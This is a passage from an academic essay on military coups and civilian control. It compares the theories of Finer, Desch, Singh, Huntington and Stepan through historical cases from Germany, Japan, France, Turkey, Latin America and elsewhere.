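When threats at home and abroad are both high or both low, Desch thinks the outcome depends partly on military doctrine, an army's settled ideas about whom it expects to fight and how. He puts Germany in the First World War and Japan from 1932 to 1945 among the countries with serious threats of both kinds, so the power of their generals, which Finer attributes to war, doesn't contradict Desch's theory.

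Desch and Finer do disagree about the United States from 1941 to 1945. Desch classes it as a country with a foreign enemy and little trouble at home, where civilian control should be firm, while Finer uses it to show how war expands the generals' power. But Desch judges civilian control by who wins when civilians and soldiers disagree, and by Finer's own account the American civilians willingly gave up their say. Both can be right about the facts, because generals may gain a great deal of influence and still be obedient. Finer calls his proposition about war narrow, and concedes that civilians stayed in charge in Britain and Germany in the Second World War.

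A weakness in Desch's defence is that the foreign threats he separates from domestic ones can cause them. Germany's parties agreed a truce at the start of the First World War, but the country ended the war in revolution, and Finer names disastrous defeat as one cause of overt crisis. A foreign enemy probably makes a coup less likely while the fighting lasts, but the danger returns if the war goes badly enough that soldiers and politicians blame each other.

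Finer and Desch largely agree on domestic threats, but later work suggests that both are too general. Gläßel, González and Scharpf (2020), in *Grist to the mill of subversion*, studied governments fighting insurgents, historically the most coup-prone setting. They found that strikes raised the risk of a coup, while riots, demonstrations and guerrilla attacks did not. They argue that officers see strikes as a sign that the rebels are winning over the population, and that employers who want the strikes stopped become the plotters' allies. Their examples are Argentina, where officers and businessmen worked together before the coup of 1976, and Venezuela in the mid-1960s, where the rebels failed to mobilise the workers, business did not turn to the army, and no coup followed.

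A worsening insurgency does not explain every cluster of coups. In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied nine coup attempts within twelve months, mostly in Africa. He concluded that increased insurgent activity had not driven them, and that countries already prone to coups had happened to have them at the same time.

### How officers choose a side

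Singh had earlier studied the part of a coup that Finer leaves out, the hours in which it succeeds or fails. *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on 300 hours of interviews, mainly about Ghana, and on data about 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. Singh describes a coup as a *coordination game*, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and so has to guess what they will do. He rejects the idea that it works like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or like an election, which the more popular side wins.

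In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, political scientist Beth Rabinowitz notes that Singh uses a standard game theory model called the battle of the sexes. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose two commanders in the capital must each decide whether to join a coup. If they choose opposite sides, their men will have to fight, and both score 0. If they choose the same side, each scores 2 if it is the side he prefers and 1 if it isn't.

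Each commander estimates the chance, *p*, that the other will join the coup. If he dislikes the coup, he expects a score of *p* from joining it and 2(1 − *p*) from staying loyal, so he does better by joining whenever *p* is above two-thirds. If he favours the coup, he expects 2*p* from joining and 1 − *p* from staying loyal, so he does better by staying loyal whenever *p* is below one-third. An opponent of the coup may therefore join it, and a supporter may help put it down, depending on what each expects the other to do.

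Most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that their own politics had little to do with their choice, and that they looked for the side that was likely to win, out of self-interest and because they did not want to waste their soldiers' lives. This would explain why coups are seldom bloody. It would also explain why plotters head for the radio station, since a broadcast reaches every commander at once and each knows that the others have heard it.

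Singh thinks the best broadcast spends little time on the justice of the cause and announces that the matter is settled. Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings made such a broadcast during Ghana's successful rising of 4 June 1979, three weeks after he was jailed over a failed coup. On the country's only radio station, he said that "the ranks have just taken over the destiny of this country" and begged his fellow officers not to stand in their way, according to allAfrica.

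The same reasoning can explain why a much stronger group failed. In August 1991 the Soviet Union's military leaders backed a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey and called off the attack on the parliament building.

Singh also finds that coups led by higher-ranking officers are more likely to succeed. He attributes this to senior officers' influence and their control over what others hear. But generals usually command more troops too, so the pattern fits the battle theory almost as well.

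One of Singh's Ghanaian cases fits his argument poorly. In April 1967 Lieutenant Samuel Arthur and about 120 men attacked the ruling council. Arthur announced on the radio that he had taken over the country, and one of his fellow plotters killed General Kotoka, a leading member of the council. Singh treats the coup as one that nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled information. Rabinowitz points out that loyal middle-ranking officers simply confronted the plotters and arrested them. She suspects that whether soldiers believe a broadcast often depends on earlier conditions, such as whether the army already thinks the government illegitimate.

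Singh doubts that public opinion affects even the decision to attempt a coup. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016), he writes that there is no reason to think public opposition holds military factions back. If he is right, the army's popularity, which is half of Finer's account of opportunity, matters much less than Finer supposed. The interviews can't settle this, because an officer deterred by public hostility would never have become a participant to interview. But Singh's warning about opinion polls is sound. The reviewer in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* had argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because its citizens overwhelmingly rejected military rule. She conceded that people's views of military rule at one time are a poor guide to whether they will support a coup later.

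The attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016 is the hardest test of Singh's view of civilians. The plotters took over the state broadcaster, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through a telephone held up to a television camera. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the main opposition parties condemned the coup. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh blamed the failure on the plotters' anonymous statement, which they had a newscaster read out, so nobody could tell who was behind the coup. The historian Danny Orbach argues instead, in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), that plotters can no longer silence everyone else and that Singh is too quick to dismiss street protest.

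Orbach also objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, where ideology may have counted for less than elsewhere. In Germany in July 1944, both the plotters and their enemies assumed that soldiers would not follow the generals while Hitler lived. Once news spread that he had survived, the plotters could no longer credibly claim to have the whole army behind them. In Tokyo in February 1936, some wavering officers seemed ready to join a revolt until the Emperor ordered the army to suppress it.

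Both cases count against the claim that ideology does not matter, but they fit the idea of a coordination game fairly well. German officers who did not admire Hitler still had reason to abandon the plot if they believed their soldiers admired him. Public loyalty to a government can likewise protect it from officers who don't share that loyalty, as long as they expect their colleagues and soldiers to act on it.

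## How far will it go? Political culture and the levels of intervention

An army that wants to intervene and has the chance may still do no more than speak firmly to a minister. Finer sorts interventions into four levels by how much civilian rule they leave in place (pp. 86–87).

At the level of *influence*, generals try to persuade ministers, as other officials do. This is constitutional, although their advice may carry unusual weight because ignoring it is risky. At the level of *pressure* or *blackmail*, they add a threat, anything from a joint resignation to a coup. *Displacement* means using violence or the threat of it to replace one set of civilian politicians with a more obliging one. *Supplantment* means ending civilian rule and governing in its place.

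Even in Britain, soldiers have put pressure on the government. In 1914 cavalry officers at the Curragh camp in Ireland said they would rather leave the army than impose Irish Home Rule on Ulster. Finer thinks this put effective pressure on the government without clearly breaking the law. Field Marshal Montgomery claimed in his memoirs that the military members of the Army Council had agreed to resign together if the cabinet set National Service at less than eighteen months. Emanuel Shinwell, the minister concerned, denied it.

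How far an army goes depends, in Finer's view, on *political culture*, the public's attachment to its civilian institutions. He judges it by three questions (pp. 87–88):

1. Do people widely approve of the procedures for transferring power, and regard power gained in any other way as illegitimate?
2. Do they widely agree on who holds sovereign authority, and believe that nobody else has a right to it?
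3. Is the public large and well organised, with cohesive churches, firms, trade unions and political parties?

In a *mature* political culture, the answer to all three questions is yes. In a *developed* one, institutions are well established and the public is well organised, but people disagree about how power should change hands or who should hold it. In a *low* one, they disagree about the same things, and the public is also small and weakly organised. In a *minimal* one, so few people have political views or organisations that a government can ignore them. Finer leaves out traditional monarchies such as Saudi Arabia, where people owe allegiance to a dynasty.

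He also lists six *modes* by which soldiers intervene: normal constitutional channels, collusion or competition with the civilian authorities, intimidation, threats to withhold cooperation or use violence, failure to defend the government against violence, and violence itself. Jay Stanley, in his introduction to Finer's book, links the first two mainly to influence, the next two to blackmail and the last two to displacement and supplantment. Stanley warns that they overlap. Troops who stay in barracks during a riot, for example, may bring a government down or only frighten it into a concession. The modes in the table are therefore approximate.

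| Political culture | How people would respond to military rule | Usual levels | Usual modes | Examples in 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | They would refuse to accept it | Influence, occasionally pressure | Constitutional channels, collusion or competition | Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Scandinavia |
| Developed | They would resist it | Influence and blackmail | The same, plus intimidation and threats | Germany from the Empire to Hitler, Japan between the wars, France from the Third Republic, the Soviet Union |
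| Low | Opinion is divided and changeable | Blackmail, displacement, supplantment | Threats, failure to defend the government, violence | Argentina, Turkey, Spain, Brazil, Venezuela, Egypt, Syria, Iraq, Pakistan, Sudan, South Korea |
| Minimal | Their response hardly matters | Displacement and supplantment | Violence or the threat of it | Haiti, Paraguay, Congo, Thailand |

These grades come from the first edition. Finer enlarged the book in 1976 and published a revised edition in 1988, so the table may not show his final judgment on any country.

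His boldest claim is that in developed political cultures, soldiers may dominate governments for years, but any open attempt to seize power will be brief and will fail. He supports this with three failed attempts, and with cases where the same armies succeeded by working behind the scenes.

### Berlin, 1920

The Versailles Treaty required Germany to cut its forces, so in early 1920 the government was disbanding the Freikorps, volunteer units full of men who despised the republic. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops in and around Berlin, demanded that the government dissolve the National Assembly and hold elections. President Ebert told him to obey or resign, and warned that he would answer a revolt with a general strike. On 13 March a Freikorps naval brigade marched into Berlin. Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing former civil servant, declared himself chancellor and put Lüttwitz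 in charge of the army.

In *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*, Brecht (1966), who was then an official at the Chancellery, recalls the night the government found it could not fight the putsch. The defence minister had asked his generals to resist, and all but one had advised against it. Seeckt's reason was that the German army does not shoot at the German army. The ministers left for Dresden and later Stuttgart. As they were leaving, their press chief gave Brecht a call for a general strike to pass on to the newspapers.

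Kapp then held the government buildings but could not get anyone to work for him. Brecht walked out with the Chancellery's official stamps in his overcoat, because he remembered how unconvincing the revolutionary decrees of 1918 had looked without them. One of Kapp's men pointed out that Brecht had sworn an oath to the Kaiser and had still served Ebert. Brecht answered that the last imperial chancellor had told officials to serve Ebert, and nobody with that kind of authority had told them to serve Kapp.

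The central bank refused to pay the putschists, and the strike cut off Berlin's transport, electricity, gas and water, according to German History in Documents and Images. Kapp had come without even a manifesto ready to print. He and Lüttwitz gave up on 17 March and fled abroad. Crowds jeered the Freikorps as they left the city the next day, and some of the troops opened fire and killed a dozen people, according to the same collection's *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch in Berlin (1920)*.

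Brecht attributes Kapp's failure equally to the shallowness of the plot, the resistance of the workers and the loyalty of most senior officials. He was one of those officials and may overstate their part, but he also notes that most ministry officials supported the President again in 1932 and 1933, when the President himself appointed Papen and then Hitler as chancellor. Their respect for lawful appointment, which had helped stop Kapp, gave no protection against a chancellor whom the President had lawfully appointed.

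This helps explain why the German army did better after 1920 by staying in the background. Finer thinks it had the final word in German politics from 1918 to 1934, but apart from the Kapp Putsch, the army always looked for a legal pretext. Even General von Schleicher, who schemed for a military government, wanted to establish it through the constitution's emergency clause.

### Tokyo, 1936

Japanese officers had a privileged place in the constitution, strong support among the peasants and centuries of prestige. But they shared power with the civil bureaucracy, the big industrial houses and two political parties. From 1930 they used intrigue, obstruction, propaganda and murder against these rivals. Small groups planned coups in March and October 1931 but never carried them out.

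The army was also split over method. The Kodo-ha, or Imperial Way Faction, wanted open military rule, while the Tosei-ha, or Control Faction, wanted to run the country through its existing institutions. According to Japan's National Diet Library, two officers who had lost their posts over a pamphlet attacking their opponents helped to provoke the murder of Nagata Tetsuzan, a leader of the Control Faction. Both then helped to start the mutiny.

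On 26 February 1936 two infantry regiments and some of the Guards left their barracks, killed several senior statesmen and occupied the centre of Tokyo. According to *Revolt in Japan* (2015), the young officers who led them wanted to restore power to the Emperor and the people, abolish the privileged classes and put the economy under state control.

Finer stresses that no senior officer, politician or popular movement joined them. None did so openly, but the mutineers came closer to success than this suggests. Willamette University's *February 26 Incident (Ni-ni roku jiken)* reports that the army minister, Kawashima, went to the Emperor that same morning, read out the rebels' demands and recommended a new cabinet. The Emperor refused. His advisers had warned him that even accepting the old cabinet's resignation would in effect give the rebels victory. Loyal troops gathered around the occupied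 area, and Storry, in *Fascism in Japan*, writes that severe fighting seemed inevitable, but the rebels surrendered within four days.

The Japanese case supports Finer for a different reason than the German one does. Japan had no general strike, and the public did little. The rebels lost because they had revolted in the name of the Emperor, who then ordered the army to suppress them. The case also fits poorly with Finer's grading, which puts Japan among the countries that disagreed about who was sovereign. All sides accepted the Emperor but disagreed about who could speak for him.

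The courts sentenced the leading rebels to death, along with Kita Ikki and Nishida Mitsugi, two thinkers who had inspired them. The army moved many officers of the Imperial Way Faction to the reserves. The National Diet Library notes that this left the faction's rivals in control and gave the army more political influence.

The next cabinet revived a rule that only officers on active duty could serve as army and navy ministers. In January 1937, less than a year after the mutiny, that cabinet resigned and the Emperor asked General Ugaki Kazushige to form a new one. Many officers distrusted Ugaki because of his ties to the parties and big business, and because they suspected him of a part in the March 1931 plot. The army's three top officers blocked him by recommending nobody as army minister. According to the National Diet Library's *Stillbirth of the UGAKI Cabinet*, Ugaki thought of asking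 the Emperor to step in but never did, and he gave up on 29 January. Four days later General Hayashi, whom the army supported, became prime minister.

### Algiers and Paris, 1958 and 1961

On 13 May 1958, during France's war against Algerian independence, French civilians in Algiers revolted as the National Assembly prepared to vote on a new prime minister, Pierre Pflimlin, who they feared would negotiate. Generals Massu and Salan took charge of the revolt, at first to contain it and then to frighten the Assembly into rejecting Pflimlin. The Assembly voted him in anyway. Finer reports that the generals were terrified, since they had broken with the legal government and gained nothing. They took up a suggestion to call for Charles de Gaulle, partly because a change of government was their best hope of escaping punishment.

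De Gaulle's announcement that he was ready to take power rescued them. Many officers preferred him to the Fourth Republic, and many civilians saw him as a way to avoid civil war. Finer argues that the soldiers broke the law openly only after this. Salan authorised a raid that took Corsica, and officers planned an operation to seize mainland France. The government had been stiffening its resistance but now gave way, and the Assembly voted de Gaulle into office.

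By 1961 de Gaulle was moving towards Algerian independence. On 22 April paratroopers took Algiers without a struggle. Four generals, Challe, Zeller, Jouhaud and Salan, declared that they were keeping the army's oath to guard Algeria, and the garrisons of Oran and Constantine joined them within hours. Most of the French army was in Algeria, and the government doubted the loyalty of the divisions in Germany. It expected paratroopers to land in Paris that night.

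De Gaulle took emergency powers and went on television to forbid soldiers to obey the rebels. The government had buses and lorries ready to block the airfields, began arming a civilian home guard, and cut off money and shipping to Algeria. Ten million workers went on strike for an hour in support. The commander in Germany declared his support for the government. In Algeria, conscripts who had heard de Gaulle on their transistor radios grew restive, and the air force refused to carry rebel troops to France. Units that had joined under pressure returned to the government's side, and the revolt collapsed within days.

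Finer concludes that the French army could impose a government when it had a popular civilian to offer, but was powerless when it defied a popular civilian. This is plausible because soldiers who have taken the government buildings still need clerks, bankers, railwaymen and other soldiers to treat their orders as valid. An openly illegal seizure makes refusal easy to justify, and, as in Singh's coordination game, each refusal encourages the next. When the army applies pressure behind the scenes, the lawful minister still signs the orders, so nobody is asked to do anything unusual.

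But the three cases are a weaker test than they look, because the army was divided in each. Lüttwitz had a Freikorps brigade and a few sympathisers, the Tokyo rebels had a few regiments, and the generals in Algiers lacked the fleet and, in the end, their own conscripts. None shows what happens when the whole high command of a developed country seizes power. Finer could reply that the rest of each army held back partly because it expected civilians to resist. Lüttwitz's colleagues had urged him to try every legal means first, which suggests they saw the danger. But we can't tell from this evidence whether they held back for that reason or because of ordinary rivalry among officers.

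### When civilians are too weak to resist

In countries of low political culture, crowds often cheer a coup, as they did in Buenos Aires in 1930 and 1943 and in Istanbul in 1960. Finer gives three reasons. The existing institutions had lost credibility or had never made sense to most people. The politicians running them had closed off any legal way to change the government. The army was popular for what it had removed, and because nobody yet knew what it wanted, everyone could hope for the best.

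Finer noticed that the difficulty after a coup is worst where civilians are fairly well organised, because the party that the army has thrown out can win the next election and take revenge. Officers who meant only to change the government therefore find reasons to keep power. This happened in Turkey after the coup of 1960. About half the voters had supported Adnan Menderes, the prime minister whom the army overthrew, and his Democrat Party had branches throughout the villages. The army put more than 400 of the party's deputies and officials on trial and dismissed 7,000 officers and 147 university teachers. More than four million people still voted against the new constitution in July 1961, and the army then insisted on hanging Menderes.

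In October the army held the elections it had promised. The Justice Party, which attracted many former Democrats, won almost as many seats in the lower house as the Republicans, whom the army favoured. The generals forced the two into a coalition. Finer predicted that the army would stay in Turkish politics for at least a generation and that the worst was still to come. The army forced out another government in 1971 and took power again in 1980.

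Where civilians are poorly organised, officers can do as they please. Syria's army repeatedly replaced governments after 1949, sometimes ruling through civilians and sometimes without them. Each change depended on which faction of officers had the upper hand. In Thailand, where perhaps one person in a hundred took any part in politics, Finer counted eight coups and seven constitutions in thirty years, with little bloodshed and almost no public involvement. Paraguay's President Morínigo put down 26 attempted coups before an army revolt removed him in 1948.

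### Does the grading hold up?

The French army's intervention in 1958 went further than Finer's scheme allows. He says that armies in developed countries usually stop at blackmail, but the threat of violence that replaced Pflimlin with de Gaulle was displacement by Finer's own definition. The change went beyond displacement, because de Gaulle brought in a new constitution and ended the Fourth Republic. Finer could reply that civilians replaced the government, since the Assembly voted for de Gaulle.

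The Soviet Union raises the same problem. Finer puts it in the second group because people accepted the Communist Party's authority but the party had no fixed way of choosing its leaders. He describes three times when soldiers helped remove leaders. Army units entered Moscow on the night of Beria's arrest in 1953, military members of the Central Committee voted against Malenkov in 1955, and Marshal Zhukov backed Khrushchev against his rivals in 1957. Finer calls this influence, pressure or blackmail. Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov four months later, which supports Finer's view that Soviet generals had power only while the party's leaders were divided. But in both countries blackmail removed the people in charge, so the line between Finer's second and third levels depends on whether one looks at the soldiers' methods or at the result.

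A more serious objection is that, although Finer says attachment to institutions prevents coups, an observer may be tempted to judge that attachment by whether coups succeed. Argentina shows how this can happen. Its people were literate and well fed, and Finer admits that it had most of the conditions for stability. By 1962 it also had a powerful labour movement and a large Peronist following, and its people disagreed bitterly about who had the right to govern. This is close to his description of a developed political culture and not very far from Germany in the 1920s. Finer grades Argentina's political culture low because a century of fraud had discredited its elections and its older parties had few roots. These are fair reasons, but the most obvious difference from Germany is that Argentina's coups succeeded.

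The argument stops being circular if the observer grades a country beforehand, on evidence other than its coups. Finer sometimes has such evidence. In January 1961, three months before the generals' revolt, de Gaulle won a referendum by a large majority. In Turkey, the government had been changing the electoral rules for years to cripple its opponents before the army intervened. The observer could also use party and union membership, and whether losing governments hand over office. Huntington later approached the problem by asking how strong the institutions themselves are.

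Events after 1962 are a fairer test of Finer's theory because they could not have influenced his original grades. Greek colonels seized power in April 1967, weeks before an election, and ruled until 1974. Finer had graded pre-war Greece's political culture low, so the coup fits his theory if that level had not risen since.

Chile does not fit Finer's pattern. He did not include it in his lists, but it had elected its presidents since 1932 and had mass parties and strong unions. By August 1973 the Chamber of Deputies was accusing President Allende of breaking the constitution, so Chileans no longer agreed on whether he was governing lawfully. This is what Finer means by a developed political culture in dispute, and he would have expected an open seizure of power to collapse. But the commanders of all the armed services seized power together on 11 September, and General Pinochet ruled until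 1990. Chile's army, unlike those in Berlin, Tokyo and Algiers, was not visibly divided.

Uruguay fits half of the theory. In June 1973 President Bordaberry dissolved parliament with the army's backing, and the soldiers kept a civilian president as a front, as Finer would expect. But the unions' general strike failed after about two weeks. Kapp's opponents had civil servants who refused to cooperate and a lawful president who had called for resistance, whereas Uruguay's president sided with the army.

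In Spain, which Finer had put near the top of the low group, Civil Guards stormed parliament in February 1981 and held the deputies overnight. King Juan Carlos opposed them on television in uniform, and the attempt collapsed the next day. The 1962 grade would have been a poor guide, but Finer had said that political culture can change quickly, especially where it is low because a dictator has banned parties and free discussion. His example was Venezuela, where parties formed underground after the dictator Gómez died in 1935, and by 1943 one was strong enough that the president needed his own party to compete with it. Spain had legalised parties and approved a new constitution by referendum before 1981, so an observer could have raised its grade in 1980 without waiting to see whether a coup would fail.

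## Are civilian institutions too weak? Huntington on praetorianism

Another way to judge a country is to examine its institutions directly, such as Spain's new parties and constitution, instead of estimating how attached people are to them. Samuel Huntington did this in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), published eleven years after *The Soldier and the State*. He opened with the claim that the most important political difference between countries is how much government they have, and that its form matters less. He grouped the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together because all three had governments that could govern. Domínguez (1998), in *El orden político en las sociedades en cambio de Samuel Huntington*, ranks the book among the most influential in comparative politics.

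Huntington began his chapter on soldiers by rejecting explanations of coups that start with the army (pp. 192–194). He disagreed with people who blamed American military aid, because most of the countries that had coups after receiving it had had them just as often before. He added that courses at American staff colleges had not made foreign officers more obedient. Janowitz looked for the causes in officers' social origins, skills and cohesion, but Huntington pointed out that officers of every class had led coups, and that united armies were no more likely to intervene than divided ones. He concluded that "military explanations do not explain military interventions".

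Huntington's examples show that no single feature of an army is enough to cause or prevent a coup, but such features may still make one more or less likely.

Huntington argues that some countries have no institutions strong enough to settle conflicts, so every group presses its demands directly. A country with a political army usually has political clergy, universities and trade unions too. He writes, "The wealthy bribe; students riot; workers strike; mobs demonstrate; and the military coup." Soldiers stand out only because their method works best. Rankin, in *Expanding Institutional Concerns of the Latin American Military Establishments*, quotes Theodore Wyckoff, who in 1960, before Huntington, called the army's political role a symptom of political immaturity.

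### Why modernising countries become unstable

Huntington explains how countries get into this condition with three ratios (p. 55):

1. Social mobilisation ÷ economic development = social frustration
2. Social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities = political participation
3. Political participation ÷ political institutionalisation = political instability

*Social mobilisation* is the change in people's expectations when they move to cities, learn to read and listen to the radio. If the economy can't meet the new expectations, people become frustrated. They may try to get ahead in business or a new occupation instead of turning to politics, but where such openings are rare, they make demands on the government. *Institutionalisation* is how far a country's parties, courts and other political bodies have become stable and valued for their own sake. Where it is low, nobody can turn the demands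 into decisions that most people accept.

Take two invented countries, with made-up scores.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Social mobilisation | 4 | 24 |
| Economic development | 2 | 8 |
| Social frustration | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | 24 ÷ 8 = 3 |
| Mobility opportunities | 1 | 1.5 |
| Political participation | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 | 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2 |
| Political institutionalisation | 4 | 1 |
| Political instability | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 |

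Country B is four times as developed as Country A, but it is also four times as unstable because its institutions are much weaker. If Country A builds schools and radio stations until its mobilisation score reaches 8, and nothing else changes, frustration and participation both rise to 4 and instability doubles to 1. To stay as stable as before, Country A would have to double the strength of its institutions.

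Huntington compared India with Argentina. In the 1950s about 80 per cent of Indians were illiterate and income per head was $72 a year. But India had the Congress Party, founded in 1885, and a civil service that dated from the early nineteenth century, and its government was stable. Argentina had 86 per cent literacy and an income per head of over $500, but it went from coup to counter-coup.

Huntington's ratios have no units, so they can express an argument but can't produce a forecast. His statistical evidence also covers only part of his causal chain. He cites a comparison of 62 countries, in which only six of the 26 with little frustration were very unstable, and only two of the 36 with a lot of frustration were very stable. The correlation between frustration and instability was 0.50, which leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Argentina and France were among the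 six unstable countries with little frustration. Weak institutions might explain those six cases, but the comparison did not measure institutions.

### Four marks of a strong institution

Huntington judges an institution by its adaptability, complexity, autonomy and coherence (pp. 12–24).

*Adaptability* is the ability to survive change. Huntington measures it roughly by an organisation's age, whether it has passed from one generation of leaders to the next, and whether it has found a new purpose after losing its old one. The Chinese Communist Party was 45 years old in the mid-1960s, but its founding generation still led it, so in his view it had yet to prove its adaptability.

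*Complexity* means having several different parts, so that one can take over when another fails. When the Tokugawa shogunate decayed in nineteenth-century Japan, reformers could turn to the emperor. The French Fourth Republic concentrated authority in its National Assembly and its bureaucracy. When the Assembly could not cope with the end of the empire, no independent executive could step in, and the army intervened instead.

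An institution has *autonomy* if it is more than the tool of one family, class or interest. A government that a few soldiers can overthrow or a little money can influence has very little autonomy. *Coherence* means that the members agree on what the organisation is for and how to settle their disputes. Rapid growth can damage it, because newcomers may join faster than they can learn the rules.

An observer can apply these criteria without knowing anything about the army. A ruling party that has never changed its leader and does not function independently of him is a poor defence against a coup, however many votes it wins.

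### From palace coups to mass politics

Huntington calls a society *praetorian* when political participation has grown faster than its political institutions. The word comes from the Praetorian Guard, which installed and removed Roman emperors. In *The Praetorian State and the Praetorian Army* (reprinted 2017), the political scientist Amos Perlmutter attributes the guard's influence to its monopoly of force in the capital, the lack of fixed rules for the succession, and the prestige of the Senate. He thinks the modern equivalent arises where the army develops as an institution before the parties, parliament and civil service do. He also lists the lack of a strong middle class as a condition, but Huntington cites research by José Nun showing that the frequency of coups in Latin America had no relation to the size of the middle class.

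Huntington describes three kinds of praetorian society, according to how many people take part in politics.

In *oligarchical praetorianism*, landowners, senior clergy and military strongmen compete through families and cliques, as they did in much of nineteenth-century Latin America. A coup replaces one member of the ruling class with another, and most people barely notice.

In *radical praetorianism*, the middle class has entered politics. Huntington says it usually does so through army colonels, because officers are among the first people from modest families to get a modern education. They overthrow a government they see as corrupt and backward in order to reform the country. Iraq in 1958 is one of his examples. Such a coup often takes more than one attempt. The plotters eventually succeed with a reassuring senior figure as their leader, and the more radical officers later push him aside,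 as Nasser did to General Neguib in 1954. In Syria, Colonel Za'im's fellow plotters overthrew him in August 1949, less than five months after he had taken power. A moderate first leader may therefore be a poor guide to the government that follows.

Students, unions and other groups then join in, and each group's methods provoke the others. In South Korea in 1960, clashes over a disputed election reportedly killed 186 students, the army declared itself neutral, and President Syngman Rhee fell. The students could bring him down but had no organisation capable of governing. The army had one, and soldiers took power the next year.

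Huntington compares a colonel preparing a coup to a Senate leader preparing for a close vote. The colonel calls in favours, makes promises and divides his opponents, so the outcome is settled before the coup begins. Chance matters less here than in Singh's account, in which officers decide by guessing what their colleagues will do. The two accounts are compatible if the lobbying shapes those guesses beforehand.

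In *mass praetorianism*, workers and large popular movements have entered politics, but the country still lacks institutions that could contain the resulting conflict. Argentina under and after Perón is the main example. The same officer corps that once overthrew an oligarchy may now try to keep the poor from power.

### From reformer to guardian

Huntington calls this last kind of coup a *veto coup*. Officers stage it when a movement they fear has won an election or looks likely to, or when the government starts to build a mass following. In Argentina in March 1962, Perón's supporters won ten of fourteen provincial governorships, and the army removed President Frondizi and cancelled the results.

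Figures that Huntington takes from the political scientist Martin Needler fit this change. Half of Latin American coups between 1935 and 1944 aimed at social or economic reform, but only 17 per cent did between 1955 and 1964. Between the same two decades, the share of coups that fell within a year before a scheduled election or four months after one rose from 12 to 56 per cent. The share involving little violence fell from 81 to 33 per cent, because more groups were ready to fight back.

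The pattern was reversed in Turkey. The voters the army feared in 1960 were conservative villagers, so a coup against their party protected earlier reforms. Huntington's claim is therefore about whom the army keeps out of power, and the effect on policy depends on what those people want.

Officers who stage a veto coup usually say they will remove a few bad politicians and leave. Huntington thinks they misunderstand the problem, because the voters who elected those politicians are still there. Like Finer, he saw that fear of the excluded party's revenge keeps the officers involved in politics. They can hand power back but keep the party out, as in Argentina, though they will probably have to intervene again. They can hand power back and let the party's successor win, as General Gürsel did in Turkey, where the Justice Party took office after the 1965 election. They can keep power and court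 the masses themselves, as Perón did, but that turns their fellow officers against them.

The Brazilian army kept power and shut the newcomers out. Marshal Castello Branco, who became president after the coup of 1964, was a moderate, and many expected him to resist the hard-liners. But after the opposition did well in the state elections of 1965, he abolished the existing political parties.

### Arbitrators, rulers and Brazil

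Finer had distinguished officers who want to govern from those who only want to arbitrate. Perlmutter developed this into two types of praetorian army. An *arbitrator* army accepts the existing social order, sets a limit on its time in power and has no political organisation of its own. It fears possible reprisals by civilians and wants to return to soldiering. A *ruler* army rejects the existing order, doubts that civilians can replace it and builds a party or ideology to support its rule. Nasser's Egypt is the standard example. In *The military and politics in modern times*, Perlmutter (1977) distinguishes praetorian soldiers from professional soldiers and from revolutionary soldiers, who serve a political movement.

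Brazil's army changed from one type towards the other, and the political scientist Alfred Stepan tried to explain why. In *The Military in Politics* he used military academy files, newspaper editorials and interviews to compare five coups and attempted coups between 1945 and 1964. He argued that the army had a "moderating" role before 1964, a term that refers to the "moderating power" Brazil's imperial constitution of 1824 gave the emperor. Codato explains in *Os Militares como Árbitros da Nação (I)* that soldiers stepped in during a crisis to get the political system working again, and that both civilians and soldiers accepted this under unwritten rules. Civilians invited the army to check a president, but nobody expected it to replace him.

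In Stepan's account, the success of military interventions depended a lot on whether civilians approved. Officers removed President Vargas in 1945 and forced him out in 1954, when much of civilian opinion had turned against him. They failed in 1955 and 1961, when they tried to stop a lawful successor from taking office and many civilians defended him.

In 1964 Brazil's officers removed President Goulart and kept power themselves. Stepan argues that the old arrangement had broken down because officers no longer believed that civilians could govern and had come to think that they could do it themselves. Many had studied at the Escola Superior de Guerra, the war college founded in 1949, where officers and selected civilians worked on inflation, land reform and education as matters of national security.

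Stepan called this outlook the "new professionalism". *Origins of the "New Professionalism" of the Brazilian Military* (online 2018) recounts how he contrasted it with the old professionalism of Huntington's 1957 book. Officers preparing for a foreign war learn a narrow skill that has little to do with politics, while those preparing to defeat guerrillas at home have to ask why people support the guerrillas. Almost any answer concerns the government, so officers become more political as they study their profession more thoroughly.

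*Counterinsurgency, military education, and the erosion of apolitical professionalism* (2018) finds the same process in France, where military schools taught counterinsurgency in the 1950s and officers later turned on their government over Algeria. Staff college syllabuses are therefore useful evidence, and they are much easier to obtain than the records of secret lodges.

But Brazilian officers had large political ambitions before anyone taught them counterinsurgency. José Murilo de Carvalho, in *Armed Forces and Politics in Brazil, 1930-1945*, describes how one faction gained control of the army after the revolution of 1930 and formed its own plan for intervention, which helped bring about the dictatorship of 1937. He sees a similar process before 1964. The war college may have given officers a more respectable theory for an ambition they already had. Stepan's starting date may also make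 the "moderating" years after 1945 look more typical of the army than they were.

### The officer corps in Huntington's two books

In 1957 Huntington treated officers' professionalism as the main safeguard of civilian control. In 1968 he nearly reversed the causal order, writing that where a country acquires strong institutions before the masses enter politics, its soldiers settle into the specialised role he called objective control (p. 222). On this view, professionalism is largely a result of good institutions.

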